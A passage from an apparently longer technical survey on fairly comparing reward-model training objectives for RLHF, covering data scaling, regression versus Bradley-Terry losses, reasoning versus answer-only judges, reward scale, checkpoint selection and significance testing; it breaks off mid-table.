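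With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out labels. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, though the researchers note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results. Extra passes over the data did not help, so the models seem to have been limited by too few labels rather than too few training steps.

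A test of two losses on 1,000 of these comparisons would probably have found no difference, because neither model would have learned much. The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3 models and one kind of label, so newer base models may need fewer.

The sweep also produced a formula for best-of-N. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have drifted from the policy's usual ones. For best-of-N the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The average gold reward, relative to the policy's starting point, is then

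$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the search gains at first and $\beta$ how quickly it starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that both change smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that $\beta$ falls as models grow. More data also gave higher gold rewards, but the coefficients followed no equally clean curve. The formula passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it from results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

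The ranking of reward models can therefore also change with search effort. Suppose one reward model has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.10$, and another has $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The first gives the higher gold reward until $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 responses, and the second gives the higher reward after that. Their ranking at $N = 16$ would therefore be reversed at $N = 1{,}000$.

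*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) looked for the missing scaling law for data. The study used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons that shared no responses. Larger samples added prompts in a fixed order, so each one contained all the smaller samples.

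For each reward model, they found the $N$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew with the number of comparisons $M$ roughly as $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. According to the formula, doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 adds only about a tenth of the total gain between 600 and 300,000. Because the curve is so flat, a modest advantage for one objective could raise the peak reward as much as doubling the labels.

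Aouad and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect this shape. They prove that no method of learning from $M$ comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the proof applied to real reward models, a better loss for comparisons could raise the curve but never push it above this limit. However, the proof assumes that every response has an independent reward, so that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. Predicting the quality of new responses is exactly what a reward model is for.

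Aouad and colleagues made one pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update and a constant learning rate, so the number of updates grew with the sample size, from one to 500. Part of the curve may therefore come from longer training rather than more labels. The curve's exact shape is also uncertain, because for the smallest model plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. All the models used the same pairwise loss, so the study shows how to run a sweep but doesn't rank objectives.

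### Noise and the value of another doubling

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used public preference data instead of gold labels. They trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. To compare the datasets' effective sample sizes, they measured how much accuracy rises when the training set doubles.

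The gain from doubling the training data depended on both the dataset and the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, gave the largest gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling. These gains were measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, more data usually failed to help and sometimes hurt, and in one comparison 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Using equal numbers of labels is therefore a poor way to match different datasets, and a learning curve on one test is a poor guide to the curve on another.

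Shen and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, which the researchers describe as fairly robust. This measure overstates their robustness, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but only 65% of its lead over guessing.

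The rule of thumb for noisy labels leads to a similar conclusion. With 30% of the labels swapped, each label is worth $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ of an unswapped one, which is like losing 2.6 doublings of the data. At SafeRLHF's gains per doubling, that predicts a loss of 6% to 12%, and the measured losses were 6% to 15%. Reward models seem to tolerate noise mainly because their learning curves are so flat.

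In one of their tests, the effect of data selection depended on model size. They compared random training pairs with the same number of pairs whose two responses were less similar. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with 1 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that tested only the smallest model would have recommended a selection method that barely helps larger ones.

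### Fifteen million votes from a forum

*WorldPM*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the sweep to much larger samples and models. The researchers built about 15 million preference pairs from votes on answers at StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in one pass over these pairs.

More training data helped on some tests and hurt on others, depending partly on model size. At every size, more training pairs made the models better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. On maths, coding, science and other questions with a correct answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two tests but got worse on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of expert science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. On tests of people's or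 GPT-4's general preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

Comparing objectives on GPQA with a 7-billion-parameter model would therefore measure which one deteriorates more slowly. The team used one learning rate for all three model sizes after checking it only at 7 billion parameters, so poor tuning could explain some of the differences. Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss, so these results can't show whether another objective would scale better.

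In the same paper, the advantage of forum training shrinks as the number of preference labels grows. The team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without forum training first. On Chat-Hard, forum training added 12.4 points when the preference dataset had about 7,000 pairs, 5.8 points with 100,000 and 4.0 points with 800,000. Unlike the samples in a nested sweep, these datasets differ in content as well as size, but a paper using only the smallest would have reported three times the benefit of one using only the largest.

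In their policy-training experiments, Raychev and colleagues cross model size with whether the judge used as a reward model reasons before giving its verdict.

### Regression and Bradley-Terry on 40 base models

Ahrabian and colleagues ran the widest test of two objectives across model sizes. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the HelpSteer2-Preference labels. Both runs used the same responses, except for the pairs that Nvidia had dropped from the preference data.

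Regression scored much higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. Averaged over all 40 models, the scores were 75.6 with regression and 62.6 with Bradley-Terry. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they were 83.2 and 68.7. Bradley-Terry scored higher on only three models, by less than 3 points each time.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found almost no difference between the same two losses on Llama 3.1 70B, which seems to conflict with these results. Ahrabian and colleagues reconcile the findings by suggesting that the gap narrows as base models get stronger and could vanish at 70 billion parameters. They cite gaps of 10.4 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 15.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

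Their own scores don't support this account. The gap for Gemma 2 9B is larger than the average of 13.1. The largest gap of all, 28.2 points, belongs to the largest model, Falcon3 10B. Averaging the scores within the three size groups that the researchers use gives the first three rows of this table, and the last row is Nvidia's result for regression on five qualities and the regular Bradley-Terry loss:

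| Base models | Number | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion parameters | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| 6 to 10.3 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 0.9 |

From the smallest size group to the largest, the regression models gain 14 points and the Bradley-Terry models gain 3. The gap between them widens with size because the Bradley-Terry models barely benefit from better base models. The regression scores also vary more, from 53.9 to 88.1 compared with 54.5 to 76.1 for Bradley-Terry, although Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model.

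The choice of objective also changes the ranking of the base models. Falcon3 10B ranks third of the 40 with regression, but with Bradley-Terry it scores 57.7, the same as Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about one seventeenth as many parameters.

### How well the two arms matched

Ahrabian and colleagues describe their setup as an opportunity for a fair comparison because the two datasets share their responses. They tuned both arms for each model separately and tried ten learning rates in each, which is more than most studies do. Even so, the regression models had far more training. Combining their batch size of 64 with the size of Nvidia's datasets gives these figures:

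| | Bradley-Terry | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | 6,766 pairs | About 20,300 responses |
| Labels | 6,766 preferences | About 101,500 ratings |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 |
| Optimiser steps | 106 | About 634 |
| Responses processed | 13,532 | About 40,600 |
| Range of learning rates | 0.5 to 5 millionths | 0.1 to 9 millionths |

The regression models trained for six times as many steps as the Bradley-Terry models. For both, the learning rate rose over the first 20 steps, which is 19% of the Bradley-Terry training and 3% of the regression training.

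The learning-rate ranges widen the difference. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. At the highest rates tried, a weight could move by a total of about 0.0005 in the Bradley-Terry arm and 0.006 in the regression arm, eleven times as far. For some models, the best Bradley-Terry rate may have been above the range tried, as it may have been for the regular loss at Nvidia.

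The winning regression arm learned from preference labels as well as ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues used a grid search like Nvidia's to weight the five predicted qualities, but they chose the weights that agreed best with the validation preferences instead of with RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry arm also used those preferences, to choose among saved checkpoints. Using preferences to set the weights probably matters less than the difference in training, because five weights can't fit much noise.

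### Capacity or too little training

The gap widens as models grow, at least up to 10.3 billion parameters. This counts against the explanation that models below 10 billion parameters can learn from ratings but are too weak to infer quality from comparisons alone, because the gap should then shrink with size. Skywork's result also counts against it. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached 93.1 on RewardBench with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and about 77,000 pairs, so models of this size can evidently learn from comparisons if they get enough suitable ones.

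Too little training is a better explanation for the scores. Chat is the easiest category on RewardBench, and the worst of the 40 regression models scored 84.6 on it. With Bradley-Terry, Falcon3 7B and 10B scored only 50.6 and 53.1 on Chat, close to chance. A chat model with 10 billion parameters should be able to tell good everyday answers from bad ones, so these runs probably failed to bring out an ability the models already had. A 70-billion-parameter model may need fewer steps to adapt, which would explain why Nvidia's Bradley-Terry models did well after a single pass through the training data.

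*WorldPM* reports a run that supports the same conclusion. The Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the Bradley-Terry loss for at least two passes over about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, without any forum data. The model averaged 81.1 over the four RewardBench categories, 5 points more than Ahrabian and colleagues got from Qwen2.5 7B with the same loss. This closes about half of the gap to their regression model. But the Qwen team derived its preferences from the helpfulness ratings, doubled the batch size and may have started from a different version of the base model. With the larger batches, two passes take about 110 steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain the improvement.

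Some evidence also suggests that simply training for longer would not help. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry than with regression, and a second pass through the data made Nvidia's Bradley-Terry models overfit. Both observations suggest a shortage of pairs. The dataset has only about 6,000 comparisons, while the regression arm had 15 times as many labels. Gao and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. A mistake in the Bradley-Terry setup could also produce near-chance scores on an easy test.

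A few runs on Llama 3.1 8B would help explain the gap between the regression and Bradley-Terry models. The first would train a regression model on only the 13,532 shared responses, in one pass with batches of 128, so that it also takes 106 steps. If its score drops from 83 to around 70, the difference in training explains most of the gap. The other runs would train the Bradley-Terry model for two and four passes at higher learning rates, and then on nested samples of a larger preference dataset. If extra passes don't help but extra pairs do, the model had too few labels. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours for 800 runs (40 models, two objectives and ten learning rates), so each run took less than six GPU-hours on average.

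## Comparing reward models by the policies they train

Developers build reward models to improve policies, so the most direct test of a training objective is to train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies' outputs. The resulting rankings often differ from those based on static accuracy. These tests are also harder to run fairly. Both runs need the same starting policy, prompts and number of training steps. The experimenter also has to decide what to do when one policy drifts further from its starting point than the other, when the rewards have different scales, and when the policies reach their best performance at different points in training.

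### Why the more accurate reward model can train the worse policy

Suppose a policy writes ten responses to a prompt, which form 45 pairs. Reward model A ranks the worst response first but orders the other nine correctly. Only the nine pairs that include the worst response are wrong, so A is 80% accurate. Reward model B ranks the best five responses correctly but reverses the order of the other five, so ten pairs are wrong and B is 78% accurate. Best-of-10 returns the worst response with A and the best one with B.

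In training, the harm from an error also depends on how strongly that pair moves the policy. Raychev and colleagues work this out for DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the policy has raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the reference policy. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the reward model labels the pair correctly and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't, and the gradients of the two differ by

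$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla\ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

An error on a pair with a large $\nabla\Delta$ therefore does more damage than one on a pair that barely affects the weights. Errors in the same direction, such as favouring longer answers, add up, while random errors partly cancel. Static accuracy counts all errors equally and is measured on a fixed set of responses that the policy may stop producing as it learns.

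### How closely accuracy tracks policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to measure the connection between reward models and the policies they train. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward model for testing the other nine, giving 90 combinations. The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-N and for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

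Policy regret is the quality lost by optimising for the tested reward model instead of the gold one. To estimate it, they computed the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the tested model and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the gold model with the same settings. If $\pi^*$ gains 2 points and $\pi$ gains 1.5, the share is 0.75. Dividing by the gold model's own gain makes results comparable between gold models whose scores have different scales.

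Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The PPO policy trained with the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by ranking second every time. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75. Still, the correlations would probably be lower in a comparison of objectives. The ten models' accuracies were spread out because their training data had different shares of wrong labels, while reward models trained on the same data with different losses often score within a point or two of each other. Random label flips are also a milder kind of error than a consistent bias.

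The relationship would be exact if the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The accuracy $a$ would then determine how much of any gain in score is real, and the integral that Wen and colleagues solve numerically reduces to

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

with $\pi$ here the number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of each extra point of reward would be real improvement, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths would be. Their best-of-N results included cases well off this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell however hard the search became, while with another it declined for nearly every tested model, even though the accuracies were similar.

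The choice of test responses also affected how well accuracy predicted regret. The pairs that best predicted PPO regret combined a response from near the top of the gold ranking with one from the middle, while the best pairs for best-of-N came from further down. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to score responses that are better than those the starting policy usually produces. Accuracy on maths problems barely predicted PPO regret on maths, with a correlation of 0.15.

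Wen and colleagues also tested whether to spend a fixed number of comparisons on more prompts or on more responses per prompt. Sorting five responses takes up to seven comparisons and yields ten ordered pairs, so a budget of 1,000 comparisons covers 1,000 prompts with two responses each, or about 140 prompts with five. Their simulation used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate labelling errors. For best-of-N, more responses per prompt made the test more predictive, but on small budgets adding more soon stopped helping. More responses had no significant benefit for PPO. These results apply to building a test set and don't show how to spend comparisons on training data.

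### Nine reward models in one training pipeline

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies instead of a gold model. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine published reward models scored the same responses. For each reward model, the chosen response was the one it scored highest, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw for all nine. The researchers then trained the Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous chatbots. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

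This design uses the same starting policy, prompts and candidate responses for every reward model. It also removes reward scale as a confound, because only the order of the scores affects the training data. The resulting policies still differed little. Their Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap that corresponds to the best policy winning 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting policy, which had 1178. One of those four was trained using Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which was near the top of RewardBench at the time. Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results.

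The same team used these results to validate its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Accuracy on the human preferences predicted the Arena results best, and the main correlation reported between the benchmark and those results is 0.77. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area in training. Metrics of how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots had almost no predictive value for these results. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that such metrics are better suited to evaluating chatbots than to training them.

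With nine policies, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics on the same nine results, so the best one probably looks better than it is. The negative figure for RewardBench is just as uncertain, and it may be partly due to their choosing reward models that already scored highly on RewardBench. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues later used to train policies, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on the human part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

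Frick and colleagues note that results from DPO on the starting policy's responses may not predict results from PPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Later, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examined which properties besides accuracy make a reward model useful in reinforcement learning, and Raychev and colleagues compared types of reward model on responses that change during training.

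### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published their experiments on creative writing. Their gold evaluator, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The researchers used these labels to train two judges at each of five sizes (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), one that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and one that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels more often at every size.

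The judges then supplied the preferences for training policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the pairs for which the two verdicts didn't cancel out. All the models were from the Qwen3 family. Matched runs had the same starting policy, learning rate and number of steps, but the number of training pairs could differ, because a judge whose verdicts cancel out more often supplies fewer pairs.

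Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those of other policies. The researchers converted the outcomes to Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The table gives the best rating reached with the answer-only judge minus the best rating reached with the reasoning judge:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
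|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judge trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but they cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, and each setting had a single run per judge.

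The judge's size mattered about as much as its format. In a formula fitted to the average of each run's five best ratings, doubling the size of an answer-only judge added 136 points, and doubling the size of a reasoning judge added 116. Giving one format a judge twice as large could therefore have hidden the difference between the formats. Larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

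The best way to divide parameters between policy and judge depended on the format. Two of the settings have 12 billion parameters in total, and they rank in opposite orders (again by the average of the five best ratings):

| | 8B policy, 4B judge | 4B policy, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge | 1645 | 1513 |
| Reasoning judge | 1402 | 1488 |

An experimenter who tested only answer-only judges would conclude that extra parameters belong in the policy, while one who tested only reasoning judges would conclude that they belong in the judge. Raychev and colleagues warn that equal parameters do not mean equal compute. By the rules of thumb for FLOP, if no pairs are discarded, a larger policy with a smaller answer-only judge takes about a third more compute than the same setup with the model sizes swapped. Written reasoning narrows that gap, which closes once the reasoning is about three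 times as long as a story.

### What could explain the reversal

The reversal may come from the training method, since only the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. Using supervised fine-tuning for both kinds of judge would have made the comparison closer, but it produced poor reasoning judges. A 4-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned to imitate a larger model's reasoning reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% with GRPO and 60.0% without training. Training an answer-only judge with GRPO would better separate the effects of reasoning and training method.

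Another possible explanation is that the gold evaluator, which also answers without reasoning, favours policies trained with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest this could happen if fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they started from when they score unfamiliar text, such as the stories of a heavily trained policy. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from on early and late stories, but did not run this test.

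They also had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two settings. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). They call this inconclusive, and it doesn't establish which side is better. But the second judge found a much smaller advantage, if any, than the gold evaluator, whose ratings for those two settings imply win rates of about 68% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80. However, the second judge used different criteria from the gold evaluator and is from the same model family.

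Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line. An evaluator that sees two stories at a time can't detect this, but someone who reads twenty would notice it. The experiment is good evidence that choosing a judge by its static accuracy can lead to the wrong choice for a given reference, but weak evidence that answer-only judges produce better writing.

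### Turning a verdict into a reward

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a scalar and a generative reward model trained on the same 40,500 human preferences, with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the base of both. The generative model was much better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Most of that advantage disappeared when the models were used to train policies, though it did not reverse as it did in the creative-writing experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the generative model won 31.4% of comparisons and the one trained with the scalar model won 30.5%. Across two reward-model sizes, two types of policy and five benchmarks, policies trained with the generative model did better in 14 of 20 cases, usually by a small margin.

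Only the generative model learned from the reasons people wrote for their preferences, which the dataset includes, so the labels weren't fully matched either. That model's lead in ranking may come partly from this extra information.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to how the generative model's verdicts are converted into rewards. GRPO needs a numerical reward for each response, usually the probability the model assigns to the verdict "this response is better than the reference". When the model reasons first, its reasoning mostly settles the verdict, so the probability ends up close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such rewards separate good responses from bad ones but give little information about which good response is best.

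Their alternative has the generative model compare all the sampled responses with one another and rewards each response in proportion to its wins. A second version counts wins against a fixed set of eight responses from a reference policy. The table shows results for the same 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward model | Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Score | 30.5 |
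| Generative | Probability of the verdict | 31.4 |
| Generative | Probability baseline with majority voting, at matched queries | 32.8 |
| Generative | Wins against the other samples | 36.4 |
| Generative | Wins against fixed responses | 35.8 |

Changing the way verdicts are converted into rewards added 5 points, more than five times the difference between the scalar and generative models. The third row shows that extra queries explain only part of the gain. An experimenter could also count wins for the scalar model, since sorting its eight scores requires no further computation. That control would show whether win counts help generative models in particular or make better GRPO rewards in general.

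### Reward scale and distance from the starting policy

Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If a reward model's scores are all twice as large and the penalty stays the same, the objective becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \\
\text{doubled:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)
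\end{aligned}$$

The factor of 2 outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. If two responses are equally probable at the start and one scores a point higher, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. After doubling, the ratio rises to 7.4, although the reward model ranks every pair of responses as before.

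Different training objectives produce reward scores on very different scales. Nvidia's Bradley-Terry scores covered a range about ten times as wide as its regression model's rating scale. Lin and colleagues' soft labels shrank score gaps by up to 22%, which at a fixed $\beta$ is like raising the penalty by up to 28%. A study that trains policies with both versions at the same $\beta$ would therefore partly be comparing different effective penalties.

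The strength of the penalty can affect the trained policy more than the choice of reward model. Raychev and colleagues varied DPO's $\beta$ with an answer-only judge and found that the best gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1122 at $\beta = 0.002$, the lowest value they tried. That 765-point range is about six times the average lead of the answer-only judges, although the ratings come from a separate set of matches. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.02$ for both judge formats. DPO uses only verdicts, so the scale of the judge's scores isn't a confound, but a single $\beta$ may still suit one kind of judge better than the other.

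GRPO removes the scale in another way. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes nothing. As a side effect, eight responses whose scores differ by hundredths of a point influence the policy as much as eight whose scores differ by several points. The policy therefore doesn't benefit when a reward model correctly gives equally good responses nearly equal scores.

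The reward's scale can also matter again if the reward has several parts. Wang and colleagues multiplied the win counts by factors between 0.05 and 10, and performance fell once the factor exceeded 1. They attribute this to unstable normalisation. But normalisation cancels any constant factor, so a likelier cause is the extra point that policies trained to reason received for using the right format. Seven wins are worth 0.7 points at a factor of 0.1, which is less than the format reward, but 70 points at a factor of 10, where the format reward hardly matters.

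For algorithms with an explicit penalty, one remedy is to divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the starting policy's responses. This equalises the spread of scores at the start of training but not the shape of their distribution, and the spread may change as the policy does. A more thorough approach is to tune $\beta$ for each arm, or to plot quality against KL divergence from the starting policy and compare policies at equal divergence. This matters because, under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, two reward models can swap ranks as the divergence grows. Raychev and colleagues could not reliably compare policies at equal divergence because their surviving KL records were partly smoothed, so they matched their eight settings by training steps instead.

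### Choosing the checkpoint

Policies trained against an imperfect reward model often improve and then get worse, so the rule for choosing a checkpoint can decide the comparison. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned from gold labels and another with the same judge before that training. The gold ratings at different points were:

| Checkpoint | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
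|---|---|---|
| Best of each run | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

Ten training steps are enough to reverse the result. A policy's rating by its own judge doesn't help in deciding when to stop training. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy with the trained judge rose from 1808 to 1972 in that judge's rating, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Reporting each run's best checkpoint according to the gold evaluator shows what a reward model could achieve if training stopped at the ideal point. Developers usually can't identify that point because they have no gold evaluator during training. Choosing the best of 47 noisy ratings also favours runs that fluctuate more. Reporting the last checkpoint avoids this selection but penalises a reward model that improves the policy quickly and then needs training to stop. In the eight matched settings, policies lost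 an average of 60 points between their best and last checkpoints with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. The answer-only judges' average lead therefore grows from about 126 points at the best checkpoint to nearly 200 at the last.

Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints using a rule that a developer could follow. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts, for which GPT-4o wrote the reference answers. The prompts came from the training distribution, so the test questions didn't affect the choice. But the validation used AlpacaEval 2's scoring method, which probably makes the selected checkpoints look somewhat better on that benchmark than on the others.

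The most accurate checkpoint of a reward model may not train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, although it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%). A study that stops every reward model at its highest validation accuracy can therefore disadvantage an objective whose reward models keep gaining accuracy past the point where they train the best policies.

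## Random seeds, tuning effort and test-set size

Even when two training objectives use the same labels and the same compute, one can score higher by chance or because the experimenters tuned it more thoroughly. Chance affects scores through the choice of test items and the random numbers used in training. Either effect can be as large as the gaps papers report between objectives.

### A paired test on 2,985 items

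RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a gap of 0.3 points, like the one between Nvidia's scores of 93.0 and 92.7, is a net difference of about nine items. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. Suppose that only model A is right on 65 items and only model B on 56. If the models were equally good, each of these 121 items would be like a coin toss, and the net difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{121} = 11$ items. McNemar's test divides the net difference by that figure:

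$$z = \frac{65 - 56}{\sqrt{65 + 56}} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.8$$

Equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, A would need a net lead of 22 items, or 0.7 points.

The test requires item-by-item results because the two overall scores don't show how often the models disagree. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would raise the standard error of the gap from 0.37 to 0.66 points.

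The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to detect a true gap $\delta$ when the models disagree in correctness on a share $q$ of items:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). Detecting a one-point gap when two models disagree on 4% of items takes about 3,100 items, slightly more than RewardBench has.

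| True gap | 4% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 34,800 | 87,100 | 174,000 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 350 | 870 | 1,700 |

Harder tests usually produce more disagreement. Two models that are each 75% accurate and make independent errors disagree on 37.5% of items.

These calculations weight every item equally, but RewardBench averages its category scores, which gives a Chat item more weight than a coding item. If the models disagree on 4% of the items in every category, the standard error of the overall gap is 0.42 points, compared with 0.37 when the items are pooled. An experimenter can estimate this standard error directly with a bootstrap, which draws items with replacement within each category, recomputes both models' overall scores on the same draw, and repeats this thousands of times.

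Tests of trained policies are often much smaller. AIME 2024, a maths competition used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on small maths tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. A single run of such a test could easily rank two policies trained with different reward models in the wrong order.

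Using the reward model's confidence in each preference, instead of counting right and wrong answers, can get more information from a small test set. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) does this to test whether typos or format changes make a single reward model less reliable. The study compares the model's confidence on each pair before and after the change, then randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large an average drop could arise by chance. The method suits one model tested twice, but it is harder to use for comparing objectives because different objectives can produce scores on different scales.

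### Four sources of chance variation

A paired test on items treats the two trained models as fixed. It can show that one model is better than the other on similar items, but a claim about objectives also has to hold for new training runs.

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The prompts and responses in the test | Resample the items |
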